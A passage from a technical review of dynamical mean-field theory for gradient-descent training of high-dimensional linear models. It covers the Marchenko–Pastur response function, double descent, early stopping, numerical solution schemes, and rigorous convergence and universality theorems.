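The response function comes first because its equation doesn't contain $C$. The training rule is linear and doesn't change over time, so the effect of a push depends only on how long ago it happened, and we can write $R(t)$ for the response after a time $t$. Differentiating the two effective processes with respect to a push gives

$$\frac{dR(t)}{dt} = \delta(t) - \int_0^t R_\Delta(t-s)\,R(s)\,ds,\qquad R_\Delta(t) = \delta(t) - \frac1\alpha\int_0^t R(t-s)\,R_\Delta(s)\,ds .$$

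A Fourier transform turns these integrals over the past into products. Let $\tilde R(p) = \int_0^\infty R(t)\,e^{-pt}\,dt$, which is the Fourier transform when $p=i\omega$. Then

$$p\,\tilde R = 1-\tilde R_\Delta\tilde R,\qquad \tilde R_\Delta = \frac{1}{1+\tilde R/\alpha}.$$

Eliminating $\tilde R_\Delta$ leaves a quadratic equation,

$$\frac{p}{\alpha}\,\tilde R^2+\Big(p+1-\frac1\alpha\Big)\tilde R-1=0,$$

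with the solution

$$\tilde R(p)=\frac{\alpha}{2p}\left[-\Big(p+1-\frac1\alpha\Big)+\sqrt{\Big(p+1-\frac1\alpha\Big)^2+\frac{4p}{\alpha}}\,\right].$$

A push has its full effect at first, so $R(t)$ starts at 1 and $\tilde R$ must approach $1/p$ for large $p$. The sign in front of the root must therefore be plus.

This function contains the whole eigenvalue distribution of $X^\top X/\alpha$. Because errors along an eigenvector fade at a rate equal to its eigenvalue $\lambda$, $R(t)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all $d$ directions. If $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues, then

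$$R(t)=\int\rho(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda,\qquad \tilde R(p)=\int\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{p+\lambda}\,d\lambda .$$

The second integral becomes singular when $p$ approaches $-\lambda$, and the imaginary part of $\tilde R$ just beside that point is $\pi\rho(\lambda)$. Inserting $p=-\lambda$ into the solution makes the square root imaginary between the edges $\lambda_\pm=(1\pm\alpha^{-1/2})^2$, and the result is

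$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\alpha}{2\pi\lambda}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}\,.$$

If $\alpha<1$, there is also a spike of weight $1-\alpha$ at $\lambda=0$, because $\tilde R$ behaves like $(1-\alpha)/p$ for small $p$. The full distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory, published in 1967. Bordelon and Pehlevan omit the prefactor $\alpha$ from the density, although it follows from their formula for $\tilde R$. The factor is needed for normalization, since for $\alpha=2$ the density integrates to 1 with it and to only 1/2 without it.

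The spike means that $R(t)$ levels off at $1-\alpha$ when there are fewer examples than parameters. A push along a direction that the data don't cover never fades. With more examples than parameters every push fades eventually, but the slowest direction has the time constant $1/\lambda_-$, which is about 12 at $\alpha=2$ and about 460 at $\alpha=1.1$. (If the inputs have unequal variances, each direction needs its own response function, a case that a later section covers.)

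### The test error at every time

The correlation function follows from $R$. In Fourier form, the solutions of the two effective processes are

$$\tilde h(p)=\tilde R(p)\big[h(0)+\tilde\xi(p)\big],\qquad \tilde\Delta(p)=\tilde R_\Delta(p)\Big[\tilde z(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\Big].$$

The label noise appears as $\varepsilon/p$ because it is constant in time. To get $C$, one multiplies $\tilde h(p)$ by $\tilde h(p')$ and averages. The noise $\xi$ has the correlations of the residuals divided by $\alpha$, and these in turn contain $C$, so $\tilde C$ appears on both sides of one linear equation. Its solution is the two-frequency correlation

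$$\tilde C(p,p')=\frac{\tilde R\tilde R'\Big[1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha\,pp'}\tilde R_\Delta\tilde R_\Delta'\Big]}{1-\dfrac1\alpha\tilde R\tilde R'\tilde R_\Delta\tilde R_\Delta'},$$

where a prime marks the value at $p'$. Bordelon and Pehlevan transform this back to real time with a double integral over the two frequencies.

For this problem one can do the inversion by hand. Subtracting the equation for $1/\tilde R'$ from the one for $1/\tilde R$ shows that

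$$\frac{\tilde R\tilde R'}{1-\frac1\alpha\tilde R\tilde R'\tilde R_\Delta\tilde R_\Delta'}=-\frac{\tilde R-\tilde R'}{p-p'}=\int\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{(p+\lambda)(p'+\lambda)}\,d\lambda ,$$

and the right-hand side is the transform of $\int\rho(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda(t+t')}d\lambda$. The noise term simplifies in the same way. At equal times the result is

$$C(t,t)=\int\rho(\lambda)\left[e^{-2\lambda t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2\right]d\lambda ,$$

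which is the excess test error, meaning the test error without the noise in the fresh label. The first term is the part of the teacher that the student has not learned yet, and the second is the label noise that it has fitted. An equivalent form contains only the response function:

$$C(t,t)=R(2t)+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\int_0^t\big[R(s)-R(2s)\big]\,ds .$$

Without label noise, only $R(2t)$ remains, so the test error can only fall during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that this shortcut depends on $X^\top X$ being symmetric. Models that multiply two different random matrices need the full two-time correlation.

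Krogh and Hertz had already derived the noise-free curve directly from the eigenvalue density in their 1990 paper, *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*. Their student was a linear unit with inputs of $\pm1$, and they averaged its squared error over all possible inputs. The final error falls linearly with $\alpha$, reaches zero at $\alpha=1$ and stays there for larger $\alpha$. The relaxation time diverges as $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^{-2}$ near $\alpha=1$, where the error falls only as $t^{-1/2}$.

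They also let the student start from random weights. With fewer examples than parameters, the final error is $(1+w_0^2)(1-\alpha)$, where $w_0^2$ is the variance of the starting weights relative to the teacher's. The extra term, $w_0^2(1-\alpha)$, appears because training never changes the student's weights in directions that the examples don't cover. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) later used random matrix theory to derive the training and test error over time in linear models.

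For linear regression, DMFT reproduces results that can also be derived with random matrix theory. We see this case mainly as a test of the method, since the effective processes also apply to losses for which eigenvalues alone are not enough.

### Double descent

Letting $t\to\infty$ gives the final excess error for a student that starts from zero:

$$C(\infty,\infty)=\begin{cases}1-\alpha+\dfrac{\sigma^2\alpha}{1-\alpha} & \alpha<1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1} & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

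Below $\alpha=1$, the term $1-\alpha$ is the share of the teacher that lies in directions the data do not span. The noise terms diverge as $\alpha$ approaches 1 from either side.

This error is the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the error of the average student, where the average runs over many random datasets, and the variance is the rest. In the effective process, averaging over datasets removes the noise $\xi$ and leaves $R(t)h(0)$, so the bias at time $t$ is $R(t)^2$. Bordelon and Pehlevan give its final value as $(1-\alpha)^2$ below $\alpha=1$ and zero above it.

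| Examples per parameter, $\alpha$ | Bias | Variance | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | diverges | diverges |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A student that predicts zero for every input has an excess error of 1. So a student with 0.9 or 1.1 examples per parameter, trained to the end, does no better than one that never trained. More data can also increase the error. For $\sigma^2=0.1$, the error falls to 0.53 at $\alpha\approx0.68$, rises to the peak, and returns to 0.53 only at $\alpha\approx1.19$.

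The peak comes from directions in which the data vary very little. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, label noise gives the fully trained student an error of $\sigma^2/(\alpha\lambda)$. This error is large when $\lambda$ is small, because fitting a small change in the labels then requires a large change in the weights. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue, $\lambda_-$, goes to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the interpolation threshold, where exactly one set of weights fits every label. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Gradient flow from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, and $\lambda_-$ moves away from zero again.

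At fixed $n$, the error rises to the peak and then falls as the number of parameters grows, which is the second half of the pattern known as double descent. In practice the error also falls at first, because small models are too simple for the task and improve as they grow. This first descent is missing here because the student always has exactly as many weights as the teacher. For very large models the error rises again, towards 1, because a fixed number of examples constrains the teacher weights less and less as their number grows.

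Bordelon and Pehlevan show that averaging the weights of $E$ students, each trained on its own dataset, divides the variance of the noise $\xi$ by $E$. Ten students with $\alpha=0.9$ each would have an excess error of $0.01+0.99/10\approx0.11$, compared with 1.00 for a single student. If one can pool the ten datasets, a single student with $\alpha=9$ reaches 0.0125.

Most of this is not visible in the training error. Above the threshold, the residual on a training example eventually settles at $(1-1/\alpha)$ times the error the student would make on that example if it had been left out of training. The training error is therefore $(1-1/\alpha)^2$ times the test error, where the test error includes label noise. At $\alpha=2$ the training error is 0.05 and the test error is 0.20. Below the threshold the training error is zero.

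### Early stopping

The time-dependent formula shows why it can help to stop before the training error reaches its minimum. Each direction begins with an error of 1 and ends with $\sigma^2/(\alpha\lambda)$, so directions with $\lambda<\sigma^2/\alpha$, which are also the slowest, end with a larger error than they began with. Gradient flow first learns the strongly varying directions, where the signal outweighs the noise, and later fits mostly noise.

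At $\alpha=1$ with $\sigma^2=0.1$, about a fifth of all directions end up with more error than they started with. The excess error falls to 0.28 at $t\approx6$, then climbs to 0.65 at $t=100$ and about 2 at $t=1000$. Early stopping matters much less away from the threshold at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=2$, stopping at $t\approx8$ gives 0.087 instead of the final 0.100, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the best stopping time gives 0.58 instead of 0.60. With the best stopping time at each of these three ratios, the excess error falls from 0.58 to 0.28 to 0.087 as the data grow, with no peak at the threshold.

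Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at a rate $\kappa$ during training, has a similar effect because it raises every eigenvalue by $\kappa$. Li and Goldenfeld derive an exact formula for the final error with weight decay, which gives an excess error of 0.27 at $\alpha=1$, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.1$. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, this is the lowest error that any method can reach from these data, so early stopping, at 0.28, is close to optimal. Both methods require choosing a parameter, the stopping time or the decay rate, whose best value depends on the noise level.

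The effect also occurs in classification. In *The Dynamics of Learning*, Liao and Couillet (2018) trained a linear classifier with squared error on inputs from two Gaussian clusters labeled $\pm1$, and derived its error rate at each time from the same Marchenko–Pastur equation. Early stopping again protects against overfitting, which gets worse as the number of examples approaches the input dimension.

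### Is double descent a phase transition?

Physicists expect a divergence at a sharp ratio and a diverging relaxation time at a phase transition, and Krogh and Hertz already used that term. In July 2026 Li and Goldenfeld extended the idea by studying the regression problem above with random starting weights, optional weight decay, and updates that each use a random subset of the examples. They solved it with DMFT and compared the results with simulations of up to 10,000 examples.

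Their main technical result describes the test error near the threshold. In the notation here, and with full-batch training without weight decay, it is

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{|1-\alpha|}\,F\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,t}{4}\right),$$

with an explicit function $F$ that tends to 1 at late times. The formula is the same on both sides of the threshold. Its two exponents are 1 for the height of the peak and 2 for the slowing down. At $\alpha=1$ it predicts an error that grows without limit as about $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$. When Li and Goldenfeld rescaled their simulated curves for different $\alpha$ in this way, the curves fell on top of each other. Weight decay limits the peak to a height proportional to $\kappa^{-1/2}$ and moves it slightly towards more data, by an amount proportional to $\kappa$. For larger $\kappa$ the simulations depart from the scaling formula, as one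 would expect of an approximation for weak decay.

Above the threshold, Li and Goldenfeld write the final test error as $\sigma^2(1+\chi/\alpha)$, where $\chi=\int_0^\infty R(t)\,dt$ is the total response to a steady push, known in physics as the susceptibility. It diverges at $\alpha=1$. Below the threshold, $R(t)$ levels off at $1-\alpha$, so the student always retains some dependence on its starting point. They call this broken ergodicity, because an ergodic system eventually explores all the states open to it wherever it starts. They also report that training obeys the fluctuation–dissipation theorem above the threshold and violates it below. Under this theorem, the way a system in equilibrium responds to a small push follows from its spontaneous fluctuations. They note that a response with a lasting part has the same mathematical form as the conductivity of a superconductor, in which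 a current can flow forever without a driving field. They attribute the good generalisation of overparameterised networks to this "rigidity".

How much of this is new? The explicit scaling function, its test in simulations and the scaling laws for weight decay are the parts that we think go beyond earlier work on this model. Most of the rest was known in some form:

- Krogh and Hertz had the exponent 2 in 1990. They also had the exponent 1, although for random noise in the weight updates and not for label noise.
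- They also had the lasting memory of the starting weights, which they explained by the directions that the examples don't cover.
- The link between test error and susceptibility is also old. *Learning in Large Linear Perceptrons* credits Krogh and Hertz (1992) with a formula for the final error under label noise in terms of an average response function. Without weight decay and above the threshold, it reduces to the same relation.

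Describing these results in terms of ergodicity and superconductivity is an interpretation, and it doesn't change any predicted error in this model. We are also not convinced that it explains good generalisation. In the directions without data, rigidity prevents the student from learning anything about the teacher as well as from fitting noise. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ the best overparameterised student that starts from zero has an excess error of 0.53, compared with 0.10 for a student with two examples per parameter. Large networks that generalise well presumably rely on structure in the data that independent inputs lack. Li and Goldenfeld suggest that the same picture may apply to other architectures and to in-context learning in language models, but they leave this to future work.

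### Solving the equations numerically

With a quadratic loss, one can solve the closed equations for $C$ and $R$ on a time grid without random sampling. Li and Goldenfeld did this with 200 steps of length 0.1. They stored $C$ and $R$ as 200-by-200 matrices and updated them with matrix products and inversions until the entries stopped changing. The curves agreed closely with simulations of 1,000 examples.

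For other losses, where the signal $u(t)$ of a training example is not Gaussian, Bordelon and Pehlevan point to Monte Carlo sampling and cite a scheme that Roy, Biroli and colleagues developed for a model of ecosystems. Take a loss $\ell(u)$ and gradient flow without a constraint on the weights. The signal then obeys the same equation as in the perceptron problem, with Gaussian noise $z(t)$ and a memory term that contains $R$. The weight equation takes the form

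$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\int_0^tK(t,s)\,w(s)\,ds+\xi(t),\qquad K(t,s)=\Big\langle\frac{\partial\,\ell'(u(t))}{\partial z(s)}\Big\rangle.$$

The noise $\xi$ has the same covariance as in the perceptron problem, and the kernel $K$ plays the role of $R_\Delta$. With $T$ time steps and $S$ simulated trajectories, the iterative scheme goes as follows:

1. Guess the tables $C$ and $R$, for example from the solution for a quadratic loss.
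2. Draw $S$ random paths $z$ with covariance $C$. This takes one factorisation of the table, at a cost of order $T^3$, and then about $T^2$ operations per path.
3. Compute $u$ along each path, one time step at a time. Every step adds up the whole past, so this also costs about $T^2$ per path.
4. Average over the paths to estimate $K$ and the covariance of $\xi$.
5. Solve the linear weight equation for new tables $R$ and $C$, at a cost of order $T^3$.
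6. Mix the new tables with the old ones to avoid oscillations, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

One pass therefore takes on the order of $ST^2+T^3$ operations. With 1,000 time steps and 10,000 paths, that is about $10^{10}$ for the sampling and $10^9$ for the matrix work. At a fixed step length, doubling the training time makes the tables four times as large and multiplies the operations by four for the sampling and by eight for the matrix work. At 10,000 steps a single table already has $10^8$ entries, which is one reason long training times are hard to reach.

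Estimating $K$ in step 4 is the delicate part. One can differentiate each simulated path with respect to its noise at every earlier time, but that costs about $T^3$ per path. A cheaper route uses an identity for Gaussian variables,

$$\big\langle\ell'(u(t))\,z(t')\big\rangle=\int_0^tK(t,s)\,C(s,t')\,ds .$$

The left-hand side is an average over the paths, and solving for $K$ takes one matrix inversion. The resulting estimate has more statistical noise, however, because $z$ is almost equal at neighbouring times. This makes the matrix $C$ close to singular, so inverting it magnifies sampling errors.

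Because nothing at time $t$ depends on later times, one can also solve the equations without iterating, by running all $S$ paths side by side and filling in the tables row by row. At each step one uses the rows found so far to compute the next row of $C$ and $R$, draws the next value of $z$ for each path given its earlier values, and then updates $u$ and the averages. This takes a single sweep, and the total computation is again of order $ST^2+T^3$. However, an early sampling error affects everything after it, whereas the iterative scheme can average over several passes. Causality also means that if the tables in the iterative scheme are right up to some time step, the next pass makes them right for one step more, so apart from sampling error the scheme needs at most $T$ passes.

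Both versions have two sources of error, which one can check separately. The sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt S$, and the time-grid error shrinks in proportion to the step length for the simple stepping rule used here. If there is a teacher, one updates the overlap $m(t)$ along with the tables.

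## What must be assumed about the data, and what has been proved?

The derivation of the two effective processes relied on several properties of the data and the training run. The table lists each property and the step that requires it.

| Assumption | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| The $n$ examples are independent of each other, and so are the $d$ inputs within an example | The average over $X$ splits into one factor per matrix entry |
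| Each entry has mean 0 and variance $1/d$ and is Gaussian, or at least sub-Gaussian (its tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's) | Each factor equals $e^{-b_{ij}^2/2d}$, exactly or up to corrections that vanish in the limit |
| A label depends on its example through a fixed number of projections, plus independent noise | The teacher adds only a few overlaps to the order parameters |
| The starting weights are independent of $X$ | The first predictions are Gaussian, and the average over $X$ involves no normalising constant that depends on the data |
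| The slope of the loss is a smooth function | The response functions exist, and the effective processes have a single solution |
| The ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays fixed | The exponent is proportional to $d$, so a saddle point dominates |
| The training time does not grow with $d$ | The number of order parameters stays fixed while $d$ goes to infinity |

The fourth assumption is easy to violate, for example by resuming training from weights fitted earlier to the same examples, because those weights already depend on $X$. The theory still applies if one counts the earlier run as part of the training, since the memory terms then include that run.

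### The theorem for gradient flow

Ben Arous and Guionnet proved equations of this type for spin glasses in the 1990s, but their method needs thermal noise in the dynamics, and gradient flow has none. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2026), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, found a proof that works without it. Their paper first appeared in 2021, and most later proofs build on it. It covers a student with $k$ hidden units, where $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, so that $w$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns:

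$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -w\,\Lambda(t) - \frac1\alpha X^\top \ell_t\big(Xw,\,Xw^*;\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The function $\ell_t$ acts on each example separately. For gradient flow it is the derivative of the loss, but the theorem does not require it to be a derivative. The matrix $\Lambda(t)$ allows for weight decay. The theorem requires its other inputs to be independent of $X$, but the labels depend on $X$. The paper handles this by appending the teacher $w^*$ to $w$ as extra columns that stay fixed. The initial value of the enlarged weight matrix is then independent of $X$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is the only external input.

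The hypotheses are:

- The numbers $\sqrt d\,X_{ij}$ are independent draws from one fixed sub-Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The function $\ell_t$ and its first derivatives are Lipschitz, which means that they change by at most a constant times the change in their arguments. The same constant must work for every value of the noise. The matrix $\Lambda(t)$ is symmetric, bounded and Lipschitz in time.
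- The starting weights, the teacher and the noise are independent of $X$. As $d$ grows, the distribution of their entries approaches a limit, and so does the average square.
- The ratio $n/d$ tends to a finite, positive $\alpha$, and the time horizon $T$ is fixed.

Under these conditions the effective equations have exactly one solution for which $C$ and $R$ stay bounded on every finite time window. The distributions of the $d$ weight trajectories and the $n$ signals up to time $T$ converge in probability to the laws given by these equations. Gradient descent has the same limit if its step size shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, however slowly. For a fixed step size, a discrete-time version of the equations holds.

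Convergence in this sense gives the limit of any average of a bounded function of the weights, but the test error is an average of squares, which are unbounded. For Gaussian entries, Celentano and colleagues extend the statement to functions that grow quadratically, which covers the test error. For other entries, the theorem as stated does not quite cover it, though some of the later results below do in their own settings.

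The smoothness condition also excludes some common models. Linear regression with squared error satisfies it because the slope of the loss is linear. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, fails because its derivative jumps. The one-sided quadratic loss that Agoritsas and colleagues used for the perceptron narrowly fails because its curvature jumps at the threshold. A tanh unit with squared error passes only if the labels are bounded, because the curvature of its loss grows with the label. The theory still seems likely to hold in the excluded cases. The conditions are mostly there to make the proof work, and other authors have relaxed them in particular models.

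The theorem takes $d$ to infinity at fixed $T$, and for some losses one can then let $T$ grow. Celentano and colleagues show that the effective processes converge exponentially fast if the loss is convex and there is weight decay, or if the loss is strongly convex and $\alpha>1$. The end point satisfies a closed set of equations that also describes the global minimum of the training loss. They leave open when the same happens for non-convex losses. A later section covers how far the equations hold when the training time grows with $d$.

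### How the proof works

The first two steps of gradient descent contain the main idea. Let the step size be $\eta$, let $k=1$, and write the loss on a training example as $\ell(u)$, where $u$ is the student's signal. Start from weights $w_0$ that are independent of a Gaussian $X$. The signals are $u_0=Xw_0$, and the first update is

$$w_1 = w_0 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,X^\top g_0,\qquad g_0=\ell'(u_0).$$

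The difficulty is that $g_0$ itself depends on $X$. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, handle it by asking what is still random about $X$ once $u_0$ is known. A Gaussian matrix acts on the directions orthogonal to $w_0$ independently of how it acts on $w_0$. Given $u_0$, one can therefore replace $X$ by

$$X = \frac{u_0 w_0^\top}{|w_0|^2} + \tilde X P ,$$

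where $P$ removes the component along $w_0$ and $\tilde X$ is a fresh Gaussian matrix, independent of everything so far. Inserting this into the update gives

$$X^\top g_0 = \frac{u_0\cdot g_0}{|w_0|^2}\,w_0 + P\tilde X^\top g_0 .$$

The entries of $u_0$ are Gaussian with variance $C(0,0)=|w_0|^2/d$, where $C$ is the correlation of the weights. The identity $\langle u\,\ell'(u)\rangle = C(0,0)\,\langle\ell''(u)\rangle$ then turns the coefficient of $w_0$ into $\alpha\langle\ell''(u_0)\rangle$. The second term is a vector of independent Gaussians with variance $\alpha\langle\ell'(u_0)^2\rangle$, apart from the one direction out of $d$ that $P$ removes. A typical weight therefore obeys

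$$w_1 = \big(1-\eta\langle\ell''(u_0)\rangle\big)\,w_0 + \eta\,\xi_0,\qquad \langle\xi_0^2\rangle=\frac1\alpha\langle\ell'(u_0)^2\rangle .$$

This is the first step of the effective process for a weight, with its pull and its noise.

The memory appears in the next prediction, $u_1=Xw_1$. At this point one also knows $q=P X^\top g_0$, the new part of the gradient, and has to condition on it as well. The product $Xq$ then has a part along $g_0$, equal to $g_0\,|q|^2/|g_0|^2$, and a part that is still fresh Gaussian noise. Since $q$ has $d$ entries with variance $|g_0|^2/d$ each, the ratio $|q|^2/|g_0|^2$ tends to 1. The result is

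$$u_1 = z_1 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,\ell'(u_0),$$

with $z_1$ Gaussian of variance $C(1,1)$. The last term is the echo.

The argument continues by induction. After $t$ steps, roughly $2t$ vectors are known, and conditioning on them removes about $t$ directions on each side of the matrix. As long as $t$ stays fixed, almost all of $X$ is still random. However, the small errors compound from step to step, so the proof assumes a fixed time horizon.

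Celentano and colleagues do the same calculation with approximate message passing (AMP), a family of algorithms that also multiply by $X$ and $X^\top$ in turn but subtract the echo at every step. This keeps the iterates Gaussian, and a known theorem called state evolution gives their covariances. In the example above, $z_1=u_1+\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\ell'(u_0)$ is the echo-free quantity. Adding the echoes back separately for each example and each weight recovers gradient descent, so the limit of AMP determines the limit of gradient descent.

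The last step is to let the step size go to zero and show that two errors vanish with it. The first is the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow on the actual data. It is uniformly small for all large $d$ because the largest singular value of $X$ stays bounded and $\ell$ is Lipschitz. The second is the difference between the discrete and the continuous effective processes. To control it, the paper studies a map from trial functions $C$ and $R$ to new ones, which one pass of the iterative numerical scheme approximates. When distances are weighted by $e^{-\lambda t}$ with $\lambda$ large enough, each application of the map brings any two trial solutions closer together by a fixed factor. The continuous process therefore has exactly one solution, and the discrete solution converges to it.

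### Minibatches, momentum and unequal variances

Gerbelot and colleagues stay in discrete time, since real training uses finite steps, and they assume Gaussian entries. In return, they can treat more algorithms. Their theorem covers momentum, any differentiable regulariser, added thermal noise, and minibatches that contain a fixed fraction of the data. It holds for any fixed number of steps and for functions with polynomial growth, so it includes the test error. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the continuous-time proof to a stochastic differential equation that approximates training with small batches.

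The theorem also allows correlated inputs. An example can have covariance $\Sigma/d$ instead of $I/d$, where $\Sigma$ is positive definite and its largest eigenvalue stays bounded. The data matrix is then $X\Sigma^{1/2}$ with $X$ as before, and the predictions are $X\tilde w$ with $\tilde w=\Sigma^{1/2}w$. In these coordinates the data matrix again has independent entries, and $\Sigma$ appears only in the regulariser. The regulariser now mixes different weights, so the proof has to allow updates that do not act on each weight separately.

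The worked example runs gradient descent on $\tilde w$ rather than the original weights $w$. Descent on $w$ follows a different path because each step, written in terms of $\tilde w$, has an extra factor of $\Sigma$. Without a regulariser, the example depends on $\Sigma$ only through the starting weights and the teacher. The general theorem probably covers descent on $w$ too, since one can insert idle steps that multiply the latest gradient by $\Sigma$, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

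### Noisy dynamics and the meaning of the response function

Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*, return to continuous time and add thermal noise. Their data come from the linear model $y=Xw^*+\varepsilon$, where the entries of $X$ are independent and sub-Gaussian with equal variances but need not share one distribution. The gradient of the squared error, Brownian noise, and a smooth force $s(w_j,a)$ drive each weight. The parameter $a$ is a short list of numbers that changes during the run in response to the current distribution of the weights. In the Bayesian application, the algorithm samples weights from their posterior distribution while it learns the prior from the same data.

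They prove that $a(t)$ approaches a deterministic curve and that the weight trajectories converge almost surely to the effective process, strongly enough that averages of squares also converge. The proof requires the force to have bounded first and second derivatives, and the distributions of the teacher's weights and the label noise to have exponentially decaying tails.

The second theorem concerns the response function $R(t,s)$, which Celentano and colleagues define by an equation without needing to show that it describes a response in the real system. Fan and colleagues prove that the response of a weight to a push on that same weight, averaged over all $d$ weights, converges to $R(t,s)$. Their proof is a rigorous version of the dynamical cavity argument, and it confirms, at least for this model, the physicists' assumption that $R(t,s)$ describes a real response.

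### Error bounds at finite size

The results so far concern the limit $d \to \infty$. Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient Descent Inference in Empirical Risk Minimization*, bound the error at finite $d$ for gradient descent on data with independent sub-Gaussian entries, and they allow non-convex losses. One version of their theorem covers averages over weights or examples. It requires only that the slope of the loss be Lipschitz, so it includes the one-sided quadratic loss. A second version holds for each weight and requires three bounded derivatives.

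The bound after $t$ steps is a constant times $d^{-1/c_t}$, where the proof allows $c_t$ to grow as fast as $t^{c_0t}$ for some constant $c_0$. Even with $c_0=1$, the factor $d^{-1/c_t}$ is $d^{-1/27}$ after three steps, or about 0.6 for a million parameters, which is too large for a useful error bar. Han and Xu think their exponents are probably far from optimal. They also expect any general theorem of this kind to meet a barrier at around $\log d$ steps.

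More useful in practice is what they do with the echo. One can solve the effective process for the Gaussian part $z_i(t)$ of an example's signal $u_i(t)$:

$$z_i(t) = u_i(t) + \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\sum_{s<t} R(t,s)\,\ell'\big(u_i(s)\big),$$

where $R(t,s)$ is now the response at step $t$ to a push during step $s$. The corrected signal $z_i(t)$ has the same statistics as the student's signal on a fresh example. The average loss at the corrected signals therefore estimates the test error, without any held-out data. Han and Xu give an algorithm that computes the responses from the training data while gradient descent is running, and they prove that the estimate converges at every fixed step, for non-convex losses as well. In linear regression, the simple link between residuals and left-out errors gave such an estimate only at the end of training. Someone who wants to stop early could use it to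 choose the moment. It relies on the same assumptions about $X$ as the rest of the theory, though, so on real data one would want to check it against held-out examples first.

### A Gaussian comparison theorem

*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, March 2026) uses a different method of proof, for inputs drawn from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. Panahi collects the signals and gradients of all training steps into one long vector and writes the training rule as an equation for that vector. The left-hand side is a Gaussian random function, and the training run is the point where it equals zero. Panahi then constructs a second Gaussian random function from independent Gaussian vectors in place of the data matrix, and extends a comparison inequality of Gordon to show that the zeros of the two functions have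 the same distribution. Setting the second function to zero gives equations like those of the effective processes, except that the memory kernels are still random.

This equality is exact at every $n$ and $d$, but it holds for a slightly perturbed version of training, with extra noise and terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. The perturbation disappears as the system grows, and Panahi uses this to prove the DMFT limit for a fixed number of steps and Lipschitz updates. The theorem assumes that the DMFT equations have a solution, which Celentano and colleagues prove in their setting, and that the relevant averages concentrate around their means.

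At finite size, removing the perturbation would require setting a real parameter to $\sqrt{-1}$. Panahi claims this but leaves the proof for later. In a test with 2,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, predictions based on the claim matched the size of the fluctuations between runs well for a smoothed ReLU but were inaccurate for the exact ReLU. If the claim holds, it would offer a systematic way to correct DMFT for finite systems.

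### Why only the mean and variance of the entries matter

Several of these theorems allow non-Gaussian entries and give the same limit for all of them. This property is called universality, and one can see the reason in the path integral. For any entries with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the logarithm of each averaged factor is the Gaussian result plus corrections:

$$\ln\big\langle e^{iX_{ij}b_{ij}}\big\rangle = -\frac{b_{ij}^2}{2d} - \frac{i\,\kappa_3\,b_{ij}^3}{6\,d^{3/2}} + \frac{\kappa_4\,b_{ij}^4}{24\,d^2}+\dots$$

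Here $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ measure the skewness and the tails of $\sqrt d\,X_{ij}$. Summed over the $\alpha d^2$ entries, the first term is of order $d$, the second at most of order $\sqrt d$, and the third of order 1. The saddle point depends only on the terms of order $d$, so skewness shifts the order parameters by at most about $1/\sqrt d$, no more than the usual scatter between datasets. This is why Krogh and Hertz, whose inputs were $\pm1$, found the same noise-free learning curves that Gaussian inputs give. Celentano and colleagues make the argument rigorous using a universality theorem for AMP by Chen and Lam.

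The expansion assumes that every $b_{ij}$ is of order one, which constrains the weights as well as the data. Suppose the teacher puts all its weight on one input, so that $w^*_1=\sqrt d$ and the rest are zero. The noise-free labels are then $\sqrt d\,X_{i1}$, which is $\pm1$ for binary inputs and Gaussian for Gaussian ones. With a loss other than squared error, this difference will in general affect the training dynamics. The theorems rule this case out by requiring the average square of the weights to converge along with their distribution, or, in Han and Xu, by limiting the size of the largest weight.

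### Data that fall outside

Heavy tails are the simplest way to break universality. Suppose the probability that $|\sqrt d\,X_{ij}|$ exceeds $s$ falls off as $s^{-3}$. The variance is finite, but the largest of the $\alpha d^2$ values of $|\sqrt d\,X_{ij}|$ is of order $d^{2/3}$, so the largest $|X_{ij}|$ is of order $d^{1/6}$. The largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/\alpha$ then grows at least as $d^{1/3}$, which is 100 for a million parameters. Gradient descent with any fixed step size therefore becomes unstable once $d$ is large enough. The same estimate with a general exponent gives this instability whenever the tail is heavier than $s^{-4}$. The theorems assume sub-Gaussian entries, which have much lighter tails than this, so their assumptions are probably stricter than they need to be.

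The saddle-point argument also fails when the labels depend on too many directions. A teacher with $k$ directions adds on the order of $k^2$ overlaps, so if $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, the number of order parameters grows as fast as the number of entries in the data matrix. The same limit applies to the student, so these theorems do not cover networks whose width is comparable to the number of inputs.

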